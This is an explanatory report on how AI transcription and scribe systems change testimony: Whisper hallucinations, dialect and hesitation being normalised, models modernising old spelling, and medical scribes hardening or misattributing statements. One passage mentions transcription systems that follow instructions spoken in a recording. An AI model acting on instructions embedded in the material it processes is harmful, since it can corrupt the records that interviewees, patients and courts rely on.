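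Anyone using Whisper to transcribe interviews should use a good silence filter. But the filter can't catch words that Whisper adds while somebody is talking, and it might treat a faint voice as silence.

Another option is to delete known invented phrases from the transcript afterwards. This works for "thanks for watching", which few witnesses say, but not for "thank you". Barański and colleagues left such common phrases off their list because people really do say them. The later *HALAS* study suggests that this gap is serious, because all seven of its speech recognition models invented "yeah" and "okay" at times, and six invented "yes". These errors are trivial in a business call, but an invented "yes" after a lawyer's question may be taken as an admission.

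Researchers have also tried changing the model itself. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) tests the effect of switching off individual attention heads, which are small components of the decoder. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) adjusts the model's internal calculations as it runs and reports results close to those of retraining.

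Retraining a model to ignore non-speech audio can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, against 61.9% for Whisper large-v3, the standard model. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the standard model. The Malay version wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, so it could omit a witness's answer of "no, no, no".

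Zolkepli addressed this by training Whisper on two kinds of clips. Some had no speech, and the correct transcript was empty. In others, synthetic voices spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and the correct transcript was the phrase. The best model wrote words on one of 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it became less accurate across 58 languages, and it still wrote words on 47.8% of real-world recordings in which a detector had found no speech.

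The tools tested in the *HALAS* study for detecting invented text made many mistakes. The best one, which uses signals from inside Whisper's decoder, missed about four in ten of the hallucinated transcripts, and nearly half of the transcripts it flagged contained no hallucination. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse overall, even though the researchers had given them the correct transcripts for comparison.

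### Hallucination rates in 2026

There is no single current rate of invented words, because the rate depends heavily on the audio. Whisper is still a sensible place to start, since people download its large-v3 model about 4.6 million times a month, by Zolkepli's count, and other developers have trained newer models on its transcripts.

| Audio | Model | Share of clips with a hallucination | Source |
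|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (room tone) | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Other sounds without voices | Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Meetings, distant microphones | Whisper large-v3 | 2.94% | Zolkepli |
| Company conference calls | Whisper large-v3 | 0.39% | Zolkepli |
| Parliamentary speeches | Whisper large-v3 | 0.05% | Zolkepli |
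| Difficult clips from company conference calls | Seven models | 21.4% to 43.8% | Barański and colleagues (*HALAS*) |

The figures for meetings, calls and speeches cover only two obvious failures: words written where a detector finds no speech, and runs of the same word or fragment. They don't count a plausible sentence invented in the middle of an answer. An oral history recorded in a kitchen with one microphone on the table probably resembles the meetings more than the parliamentary speeches.

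The two rows on conference calls come from the same collection of recordings. For *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues had people listen to the clips on which the models disagreed most. The high percentages therefore don't describe ordinary use, but the error counts give a minimum rate for the whole collection. The annotators found errors of this type in 858 of Whisper large-v3's transcripts, and the collection has 57,390 segments, so at least 1.5% of the segments went wrong. Across the seven models, this minimum ranges from 1.3% to 2.6%. The problem has clearly persisted since the 2023 study, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of the errors in *HALAS* are single words, which the earlier study would not have counted.

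Other companies' models also hallucinate. Three of the seven models are Nvidia's, and they hallucinated on 30% to 34% of the difficult clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, tested other systems on recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, produced text for 4.5%.

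General-purpose models that accept audio can also do badly. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such models noise and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2%, while the open model Llama-Omni2 was right almost every time. The question implies that there is a speaker, so a plain request for a transcript might well have led the models to invent less. The GPT and Gemini models are also no longer new.

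The newest commercial products probably invent far fewer words. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, December 2025) reports that an OpenAI transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. OpenAI didn't publish the rate itself, so a hospital or court can't tell how many hallucinations remain. The Decoder lists word error rates of 2.3% to 3% for leading systems, but those figures combine hallucinations with other errors.

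Newer systems can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's current transcription models accept a list of names and terms that may come up, and its *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers to check that the transcript doesn't contain listed words that nobody spoke. A law firm would naturally list the people in the case, and inserting those names by mistake would do the most harm. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes transcription systems that follow instructions spoken in the recording. This could affect interviews, where people say things like "don't write that down".

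### Whose testimony is most exposed

In the 2023 tests, Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from speakers without it. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected pauses were part of the reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

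Pauses seem to be only part of the explanation, and the evidence for their effect is weaker than this contrast suggests. Segments with hallucinations were 29% silent on average, compared with 26% for segments without them. Using a statistical model that allowed for other differences, the researchers estimated that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra words raise them by about 75%.

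The length of the pause probably matters a great deal. Barański and colleagues (2025) added noise to 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of noise led to hallucinations in 0.3% of the recordings, ten seconds in 11.9% and thirty seconds in 44.5%. The noise came before or after the speech, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a pause in the middle of an answer, but the results suggest that hallucinations are unlikely with an ordinary hesitation and much more likely with a long silence.

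Studies of hesitant speech have had similar results. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) found only a weak, statistically non-significant link between silent blocks in stuttered speech and Whisper's errors. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compared thirteen speakers and found a roughly average number of transcription errors for the one who hesitated most. Most of his hesitations were "ums" and "uhs", which the software usually transcribed correctly.

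Aphasia is the only condition for which these studies measured a higher hallucination rate. For dementia, they provide observations but no comparable rate. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper hallucinated when it failed to recognise what speakers with dementia said, and produced no text when they spoke very quietly. Other illnesses that leave people breathless or exhausted could have similar effects, but that is an inference.

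Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people and second-language speakers may also be at greater risk, because they may pause more. Their data don't confirm either suggestion. Age had no significant effect in their statistical model, and the estimate for first language was too imprecise to be useful. Native speakers' odds could have been anywhere from a tenth to six times those of other speakers. The Dutch study found hallucinations in transcripts of older people's speech, but it had no younger group for comparison.

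Second-language speakers may face an extra risk of having words invented for them if an archive tries to preserve their hesitations. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes using a sample prompt to make Whisper keep fillers such as "uh". In one speaker's transcript, Whisper then inserted "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase", which the speaker never said. The clause didn't appear when the researchers left out the prompt.

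None of these studies tested traumatised people, so the risk to them is inferred. The inference is plausible because someone describing an assault or a death may stop for ten seconds or more, cry, or drop to a whisper, leaving speech recognition with little clear speech to transcribe. An invented sentence could also do the most harm at these moments, and if nobody has kept the recording, the speaker may be unable to prove that she didn't say it.

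## Dialect, hesitation and old spelling removed

Normalisation, the switch to standard written language, affects dialect, hesitation, mixed languages and old spelling. It can keep a speaker's meaning while changing their words. In a Florida oral history archive, for example, a speaker said "it was so many of us today", but the transcript has "there were so many of us today". *A Meeting of Two Worlds* (Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) reports this and similar changes, found when linguists began working with the archive's transcripts. The normalised sentence still tells a reader that there was a crowd, but it removes evidence of how people in that town talked, and the transcript does not show that anything was changed.

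Putting a dialect into standard English easily introduces errors if the transcriber doesn't understand the dialect. Many of the Florida speakers use African American Language, also called African American English. In this variety, a stressed "been" places an event in the distant past. Suppose a tenant tells a housing court, "I been paid the rent", meaning that she paid it long ago. A typist or a language model that takes this for careless English might write "I have been paid the rent", which means that she received the rent. Simmons and colleagues warn that transcribers who don't know the dialect may add "has", "have" or "had" before "been" without realising that this changes the meaning.

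### Why software tidies speech

Speech recognition models learn from a mix of verbatim and tidied transcripts, which usually aren't labelled by style. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* tests the effect by training versions of Whisper on different mixtures. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the models kept hesitations in some places and dropped them in others. When only 10% were verbatim, the model scored 2% on a measure of how well it reproduced hesitations, repetitions and broken-off words. A model trained on the same mixture, with each transcript labelled by style, scored about 80%.

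So the software can detect hesitations even when it leaves them out. In another test, the researchers kept the trained model unchanged and taught it only the labels, using English recordings. Its score on German hesitations rose from 10% to 79%. Whether a witness's "um" appears in the transcript may therefore depend on what the people who wrote the training transcripts chose to leave out.

The same thing happens on a small scale with numbers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), Whisper mostly writes numbers as digits, while the model Canary-1B always writes them as words, because they were trained differently. The researchers could get Whisper to use words more often by giving it a sample text with dates and percentages spelled out.

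Dialect grammar puts speakers at a further disadvantage because speech recognition identifies each word partly from its neighbours. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite an experiment in which three speech recognition models beat human listeners on coherent sentences but only matched them when the surrounding words were scrambled. The models evidently rely a good deal on familiar word sequences, and African American English is rare in the text that language models learn from. Mojarad and Tang cite estimates that it accounts for 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open collections. Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream English.

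Cleanup tools go further because they are instructed to produce readable text. A language model told to correct grammar will probably treat "they walking" as a mistake.

Removing dialect, hesitation and old spelling also removes evidence. A speaker who says "It was March. It was, it was March" may be talking herself into a date, but if the transcript has only "It was March", she seems confident. Repetition can also be emphasis. Elam's *Efficiency and Integrity* describes a transcription system he built for the Japanese Cultural Center of Hawaiʻi, in which transcribers listen to each recording again, partly to tell emphasis from error. Simmons and colleagues suggest that a speaker who returns to the dialect she grew up with may be reaching an emotionally difficult part of her story, even if none of her words express emotion. Readers can't see that change in dialect if software has standardised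 the whole interview.

### Korean and Cantonese interviews

The Korean Memories Project interviews people in South Korea who are eighty or older, a generation that lived through Japanese rule, the Korean War and the country's rapid modernisation. *Between Speech and Text* (Wrigglesworth, 2026) describes how the project used fifty of these interviews to compare ClovaNote, a transcription system made specifically for Korean, with TurboScribe, which is based on Whisper. The two systems left out different things and made different kinds of mistakes, but both consistently standardised dialect, removed repetitions and hesitations, and restructured what people said into a more coherent story.

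ClovaNote, a Korean product, didn't preserve Korean dialects, though it may well recognise them better than a general product does. The researchers analysed representative transcripts, so their results show a pattern but not how often each change occurs.

Reordering the account is probably the most serious of these changes. A woman describing her family's flight in 1950 might tell events out of order and return twice to the same bridge. Putting the events in sequence and mentioning the bridge only once makes her account easier to follow, but readers can no longer tell which part she kept returning to.

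Speech that mixes languages is harder for the software to transcribe. For *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) recorded five people aged 65 or over from New Zealand's Cantonese-speaking community and encouraged them to use any language they liked. One man moved between English, te reo Māori, Cantonese and a related variety called Taishanese. The team transcribed nine and a half minutes of his interview by hand and used the transcript to score eight versions of Whisper.

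The large-v3 model achieved the best word error rate, 12.10%, when the researchers didn't specify a language and Whisper's language detector, oddly, classed the recording as te reo Māori. When they specified English, the same model's rate was 30.05%. A rate of 12.10% is respectable for an oral history, but Wong and colleagues stress that the model achieved it by sacrificing the speech that wasn't in English.

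In a longer extract, the man explained that his mother came from Hong Kong and that his parents used different words for the same things. He gave the Cantonese and Taishanese words for "bowl", which sound roughly like "wun" and "wen". An older Whisper model, large-v1, transcribed them as "Wan and Wan", removing the difference he was describing. None of the models could tell the two varieties apart in the phrase the researchers used for comparison. Large-v1 also turned the English word "bowl" into "bull" and the Taishanese for "thank you" into "or Dear", but a reader might notice those errors.

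The test used a few minutes of one man's speech, so the exact rates could easily differ for another speaker. The time saved is much less doubtful. Whisper processed all 12 hours and 42 minutes of recordings in five hours, not including corrections, while the team estimated that people would need 508 hours to transcribe them.

Whisper sometimes translates speech instead of transcribing it. In *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool*, Lim tried it on interviews for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting and found that it tended to translate Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, into English. It did this less when Lim told it to expect Tagalog. Even if the translation is good, a reader who takes it for a transcript will think the person was speaking English.

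Transcribers have no obvious way to write some of these languages faithfully. Cantonese speakers usually learn to write a standard based on Mandarin, and schools rarely teach written Cantonese. The German dialects recorded for *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) have no widely used spelling, so the researchers transcribed each recording in an improvised spelling based on pronunciation and also translated it into Standard German. This takes five to eight minutes of work per minute of speech, but it lets readers see both what the speaker said and what it means.

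### African American Language in Florida's oral histories

The Joel Buchanan Archive at the University of Florida holds more than 700 interviews with Black elders in Florida and the Gulf South. To study the elders' language, Simmons and colleagues trained students to mark seven grammatical features in 220 of the interviews.

| Feature | Example | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Verb doesn't match its subject | "They was just across the park from me" | 3,864 |
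| No "is" or "are" | "We so old now" | 2,674 |
| More than one negative | "They won't let me walk nowhere" | 1,289 |
| "It" or "they" for "there" | "It's some coffee in the kitchen" | 560 |
| "Done" for a completed action | "They done asked too much of me" | 176 |
| "Be" for a habit | "We always be hungry when we smell that food" | 118 |
| "Been" for the distant past | "I been cleaned up the kitchen" | 82 |

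An editor who standardised these dialect features alone would change the average speaker's words about forty times per interview. The rarest features also have some of the most specific meanings. "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker does this habitually, while "I am in my office by 7:30" leaves that less clear.

The archive's records don't show who transcribed which interview, so the researchers couldn't find out why somebody had changed "it was so many of us". They wrote a guide to prevent such changes. For most of the dialect features it covers, the guide gives the standard English version that transcribers must not substitute. The researchers also suggest that oral historians who want a verbatim first draft use CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that keeps fillers and false starts, because the original Whisper often omits them.

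A human reviewer may not notice when software has standardised a sentence. The University of Florida also gave students in a computational linguistics course an hour's lecture on these features, then asked them to mark up a text. Those who had grown up with other kinds of American English often failed to notice a missing "is" or "are". A reviewer who doesn't notice the missing word may also not notice when software has added it.

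Mojarad and Tang ran five speech recognition systems on recordings of 223 African American speakers and compared utterances that included "is" or "are" with utterances where the speaker left the verb out. Without the verb, the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher. In a second set of utterances, the difference was 3 to 9 points. The reference transcripts keep the dialect, so an inserted "is" counts as an error. This may explain part of the difference, but the researchers didn't check what the systems had written where the verb was missing.

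The larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but their accuracy fell at least as much when speakers left out the verb. All five systems are small or old by current standards, and one is the smallest version of Whisper, so the results may not hold for the products archives now buy.

The scoring can also count a faithful transcription as a mistake. One of the systems often seemed to write "tes" when a speaker pronounced "test" that way, which was scored as wrong because the reference transcripts use standard spelling.

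### Accuracy gaps between groups

Transcription software also makes ordinary errors more often with people whose speech is further from the standard. The best-known measurement of this is a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), it found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the software processed the sound rather than to vocabulary or grammar.

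Those systems are long out of date. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial products as they stood in 2022. They found average error rates of 23% for Chicano speakers, 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. But the study had only four speakers from each group, reading from a word list.

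The most recent study, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompted sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Errors have become much rarer for everyone, but this model still makes about three times as many for Black speakers as for white speakers. That ratio is higher than in 2020, but the two tests used different speech, so the results don't show that it has grown.

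Whisper large-v3 had the smallest racial gap in percentage points, 10.25% against 9.42%, which could be due to chance. The study also found no sign that newer systems, which use a full language model to write the text, widen the gap. This is a common worry because language models learn mostly from standard English.

Ginjala and colleagues had everyone read the same sentences, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out dialect grammar such as "I been cleaned up the kitchen". Their results therefore show how software handles different voices and accents. It would probably make more mistakes with people talking freely about their lives.

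Accent also affects transcription accuracy. In the same study, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6% for the much smaller Whisper model. About half of large-v3's errors were added words. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript has "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". In Elam's tests, leading systems were more than 97% accurate for native English speakers in clean recordings, but roughly 90% accurate for Japanese speakers of English. Accuracy for the Japanese speakers often fell to the low 80s in less controlled recordings. In Hawaiʻi, the errors included surnames and the names of plantation camps, which descendants are likely to search for.

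Gaps in accuracy between accents may not close by themselves. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, most of it spoken as a second language. In each collection, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the most errors. The gap clearly shrank over time in only two of the eight, and in one of those it had begun to grow again. Developers notice when a new model gets worse at mainstream American English because they test every model on it, but they test other accents only sometimes.

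### How well court reporters do

It is fairer to compare transcription software with working human transcribers than with a perfect typist. In *Testifying while black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters, whose certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy on tests that don't cover nonstandard dialects. According to Vice, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences of everyday African American English, recorded by nine native speakers.

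In a study of how court reporters transcribe African American speech, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, producing 2,241 transcriptions. On average they got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct, according to Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, the lead author's own account. Most importantly for testimony, errors changed the content in 31% of the transcriptions, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives the example "That cop partner been got transferred", which means that the transfer happened a good while ago. One reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", which mistakenly names the partner and omits that the transfer happened long ago.

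Black court reporters did not do significantly better than their colleagues. This suggests that courts can't solve the problem just by hiring more Black reporters, and that reporters of any background would need training in the dialect.

The reporters got about 17% of words wrong, roughly twice the best model's error rate for Black speakers in 2026. These figures don't show that software is better, because the reporters were transcribing dialect while the models were transcribing prompts read aloud. Running current models on Jones's 83 sentences would be a much better test. Jones's study does show that a court can't assume a certified human transcript of a Black witness is accurate.

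### Old letters, diaries and typed files

Language models that accept images can now read old handwriting, and the best read English documents very well. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, a historian's blog post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched expert typists and did not hallucinate. Its remaining errors came largely from "fixing" the original's punctuation, capitals and spelling. A documentary editor writing in American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* was equally impressed.

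The historian's team tests models on 10,000 words of English-language records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes two scores. The strict score counts every difference from the correct text, and the other ignores capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents and seldom affect the meaning. Generative History later reported word error rates for Gemini 3.1 of 5.59% on the strict score and 1.91% on the other, so about two-thirds of the errors involved only capitals or punctuation. Most readers won't mind those, but modernised spelling can matter more. If a soldier wrote "I have not herd from you", correcting the spelling removes evidence of his schooling and makes him look better educated than he was.

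A second model can catch some of the first model's mistakes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcriptions, it caught 74 of 139 errors. This method is probably weakest on normalisation, because if both models tend to modernise spelling, they will produce the same wrong word.

Results are much worse outside English. *METATR* (2026), a test covering many languages and scripts, found that Gemini 3 Pro misread 28.5% of handwritten characters, Claude Opus 4.5 31.2% and GPT-5.1 59.5%. Newer models may do better, but handwriting recognition in general can't be called solved.

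Models modernise printed books too. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) describes using Claude to read Estonian-German dictionaries from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Claude transcribed the German accurately, except that it tended to replace historical spellings with modern ones. It even corrected one of the printer's mistakes, which a dictionary user may appreciate but a historian of printing would not.

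*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) used one program to transcribe Latin legal manuscripts and then used Gemini to correct the text without the image. The researchers reminded Gemini that the Latin was medieval, not classical, and told it not to add punctuation unless necessary. These are sensible precautions against normalisation, but a model without the image can only judge whether a word is likely.

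Telling a model not to correct anything doesn't reliably stop it. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested this on 175 pages, most of them typewritten, from the files of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Investigators use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did to them. Where a model accepted instructions, the researchers told it to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible. The models still corrected some misspellings and left others, so a historian can't treat the ones that remain as a fair sample of the typist's habits. Qwen 3.6, the most accurate on a typical page, corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

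Several models also filled unreadable patches with plausible words, and different models wrote different words. In lists of names, they added people who weren't in the original and replaced one person's name with another's, usually where the original name was legible. Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of only 1.72%, but a wrong name barely affects that figure. An older program, DocTR, generally left the spelling alone but misread more words. DocTR's garbled names could be safer in a file that might show who was in a prison, because a reader can see that they need checking.

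The Uruguayan tests covered only models that run on a researcher's own computers, because the archive is too sensitive to send to an outside company. The strongest commercial models might make fewer such changes, but many archives of testimony about state violence will face the same restriction.

### The case for a tidier transcript

Some of this tidying is useful. Old documents spell the same word in several ways, which makes them hard to search. In *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models*, Domingo and Casacuberta (2025) build tools that convert historical spelling to modern standards. A reader who searches for "physician" can then find "phisitian", and loses nothing if the archive also keeps the original. According to *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), however, a model that modernises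 vocabulary without marking the change is "altering the source".

Living speakers have a stronger claim to an edited transcript, because an exact record of their hesitations or dialect can embarrass them. Oral historians at the University of Florida discourage big changes to what people say, but agree when speakers ask for a more polished transcript. Another programme, in a guide quoted by Simmons and colleagues, tells transcribers that the text "should not embarrass the narrator" and that they should make verbs agree with their subjects. The motive is kind, but correcting the verbs for this reason implies that a dialect's grammar is embarrassing.

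Writers have also used dialect spelling to demean people, and an archive that rejects such spellings isn't erasing anybody's voice. Frances Gage published a famous speech by the abolitionist Sojourner Truth in what readers would take for Black dialect, though Truth's first language was Dutch. The Federal Writers' Project's narratives of slavery use "wuz", which sounds the same as "was" and only makes the speaker look ignorant.

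The risk of caricature is a good argument against phonetic spelling, but a much weaker one against keeping a speaker's grammar. Transcribers following the Florida guide write "been" rather than "bin" but leave "She walk to the store" unchanged, so readers get the speaker's own sentence without a caricature of her accent.

Hesitations are harder to edit because the same "um" can be a habit in one sentence and real doubt in the next. A speaker who reads her transcript can say which it was and decide whether to keep it. If software removes it from the first draft, she may never find out that it was removed.

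## Medical histories: how a note changes what the patient said

Leaving a patient's "ums", false starts or dialect words out of a medical note is rarely a fault. But many people rely on the note as a record of what the patient said. A surgeon may read it before operating, and years later an insurer or a court may treat it as the patient's own account of when the pain began.

AI scribes now draft many of these notes. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) cites a survey in which 40% of 598 British GPs said they used one. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use, and that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found them mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses.

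### How a scribe writes a note

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suki, an American AI scribe, produces a note. The software first takes information about the patient and the appointment from the health record. Speech recognition then transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note that suits the doctor's specialty. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* reports that some scribes also write patient letters, referrals and discharge letters. One mistake can therefore end up in several documents.

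Many notes have four parts, known by the initials SOAP. The subjective part is for what the patient reports, and the objective part is for what the clinician measured or observed. The assessment gives the clinician's view of what is wrong, and the plan lists what should happen next. Moving "red, swollen knee" from the subjective part to the objective part would turn the patient's report into a clinician's observation.

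A note can misstate testimony even if every word in it comes from the conversation. To write an accurate one, the language model has to work out who said each thing, how sure they were and whether they later took it back, then fit the result into a template. Models have probably learned from notes in which every section contains something, which may make them more likely to fill a section that should be empty.

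### Hardening and similar changes

The summary of the mill worker's answer presented her uncertain memory as fact, and a medical note can do the same with a guess or a plan. Several other changes look similar but alter something else. Suppose a patient says, "My mum thinks I might have had a fit last spring."

| What changes | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| Certainty (hardening) | Patient had a fit last spring. |
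| Source | Patient thinks she may have had a fit last spring. |
| Time | Mother thinks patient may have had a fit in April 2026. |
| Person | Patient thinks her mother may have had a fit last spring. |

The more definite version records the mother's guess as a medical event, and the patient could lose her driving licence as a result. It does have the right person and season, and it may even be true.

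When a note changes the source of a statement, it also changes who vouches for it. Here the patient seems to suspect a fit herself, when she was only passing on her mother's opinion. Making the clinician the source is worse, because a later reader will think that a professional observed something the patient only described.

The patient might also say later, "No, sorry, the hospital said I'd fainted." If the note still mentions a possible fit, it keeps a statement that she withdrew. This differs from hardening because a withdrawn statement may have been definite when the speaker made it. It also isn't a hallucination, since the word "fit" appears in the transcript.

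### Testing three commercial scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors like these in notes written by three commercial scribes, which they don't name. In the summer of 2026 they ran the same 142 consultations through each product and collected 565 notes. One product wrote two styles of note for each consultation.

None of the consultations involved real patients. In 57, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the scribes worked from replayed audio and the third from a transcript. None had access to a patient record, though many scribes in real clinics do.

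The researchers used AI models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of mistake on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and discarded those it classed as unimportant, which left 5,898. Then Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each checked every remaining error against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

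Only 618 errors survived, and many of these were the same mistake counted more than once, so the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one surviving error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, the share is 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the supposed errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. One, a study author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and the other, who was independent, agreed with 12 of 12. But they also agreed with all 13 rejected errors that the researchers had mixed in. The samples are too small to show whether the models had rejected real errors or clinicians tend to agree with any supposed error they are shown.

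The researchers' own scripts lowered the overall error rate, even though 30 of them contained deliberate traps. The scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the recorded British consultations, compared with 18.3% for the scripts with traps and 13.5% for those without. The overall rate of 31.3% therefore depends heavily on the mixture of material and can't be taken as the error rate for scribes in general. The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but they have published their prompts and all 618 findings.

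### What the scribes changed

The individual cases are better evidence than the percentage, because a reader can judge each one.

In one consultation the patient said the pain "started yesterday", but the note recorded it as "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The scribe had counted back from the day the researchers played the recording. In a real clinic this calculation could be correct, and it would help someone reading the note a month later. But the patient never gave a date, and the note presents one as part of her account. The same scribe also turned "last December" into December 2025, which contradicted the age the patient had given. If a patient later claims compensation for an injury, a wrong date like this will look like her own mistake.

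Two of the scribes wrote up telephone calls as physical examinations. Fox and colleagues found this in ten consultations whose transcripts make clear that no examination took place. In one, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, a temperature that the patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's measurements as an impossible 13.7°C.

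The scribes also filled gaps in the recording. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one of them supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A man who introduced himself as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". Access to the patient's record would probably prevent both errors, but it wouldn't supply everything a microphone misses. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note lists an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so an invented allergy could lead them to withhold it.

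Several of the clearest cases of hardening involve plans. One clinician asked for an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which reception still had to arrange. The note recorded the ECG as done in clinic that day, so the next doctor might look for a result instead of booking the test. When another clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescriptions. Fox and colleagues counted 46 findings of these two kinds across all three products and graded 44 of them as likely to affect treatment or safety.

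The retraction also came from a clinician, who proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still) and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." One of the notes included "Thumb spica applied". Two products made this mistake, but in a single consultation, so nobody knows how common it is. But patients often correct themselves, as the mill worker did when she changed two years to three. Fox and colleagues found no category for this error in the published classifications, which suggests that earlier audits weren't looking for it.

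A few notes reversed what the patient had said. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note records both as denied. "Denies" is standard medical shorthand for "says she doesn't have". A lawyer reading the note years later would read that the patient had denied the symptoms she came in with.

### What doctors notice when they read the notes

Omissions are usually the most common error that human auditors find, though they are harder to illustrate because there is no text to quote. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe with real patients and reviewed 356 of the drafts from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%,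 and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. They also found that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

The physicians' examples include most of the changes described above. One scribe note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another recorded a medicine stopped years ago as stopped yesterday. A clinician's remark about a side effect became the patient's complaint. One change was the opposite of hardening, turning an appointment at a spine clinic into a referral that somebody still had to make. The serious omissions included a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

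Taylor and colleagues got the 18% figure by asking doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included. The doctors answered from memory, usually a few hours after the appointment, and nobody asked the patients. A patient who had spent five minutes explaining why she was afraid of an operation might have answered differently.

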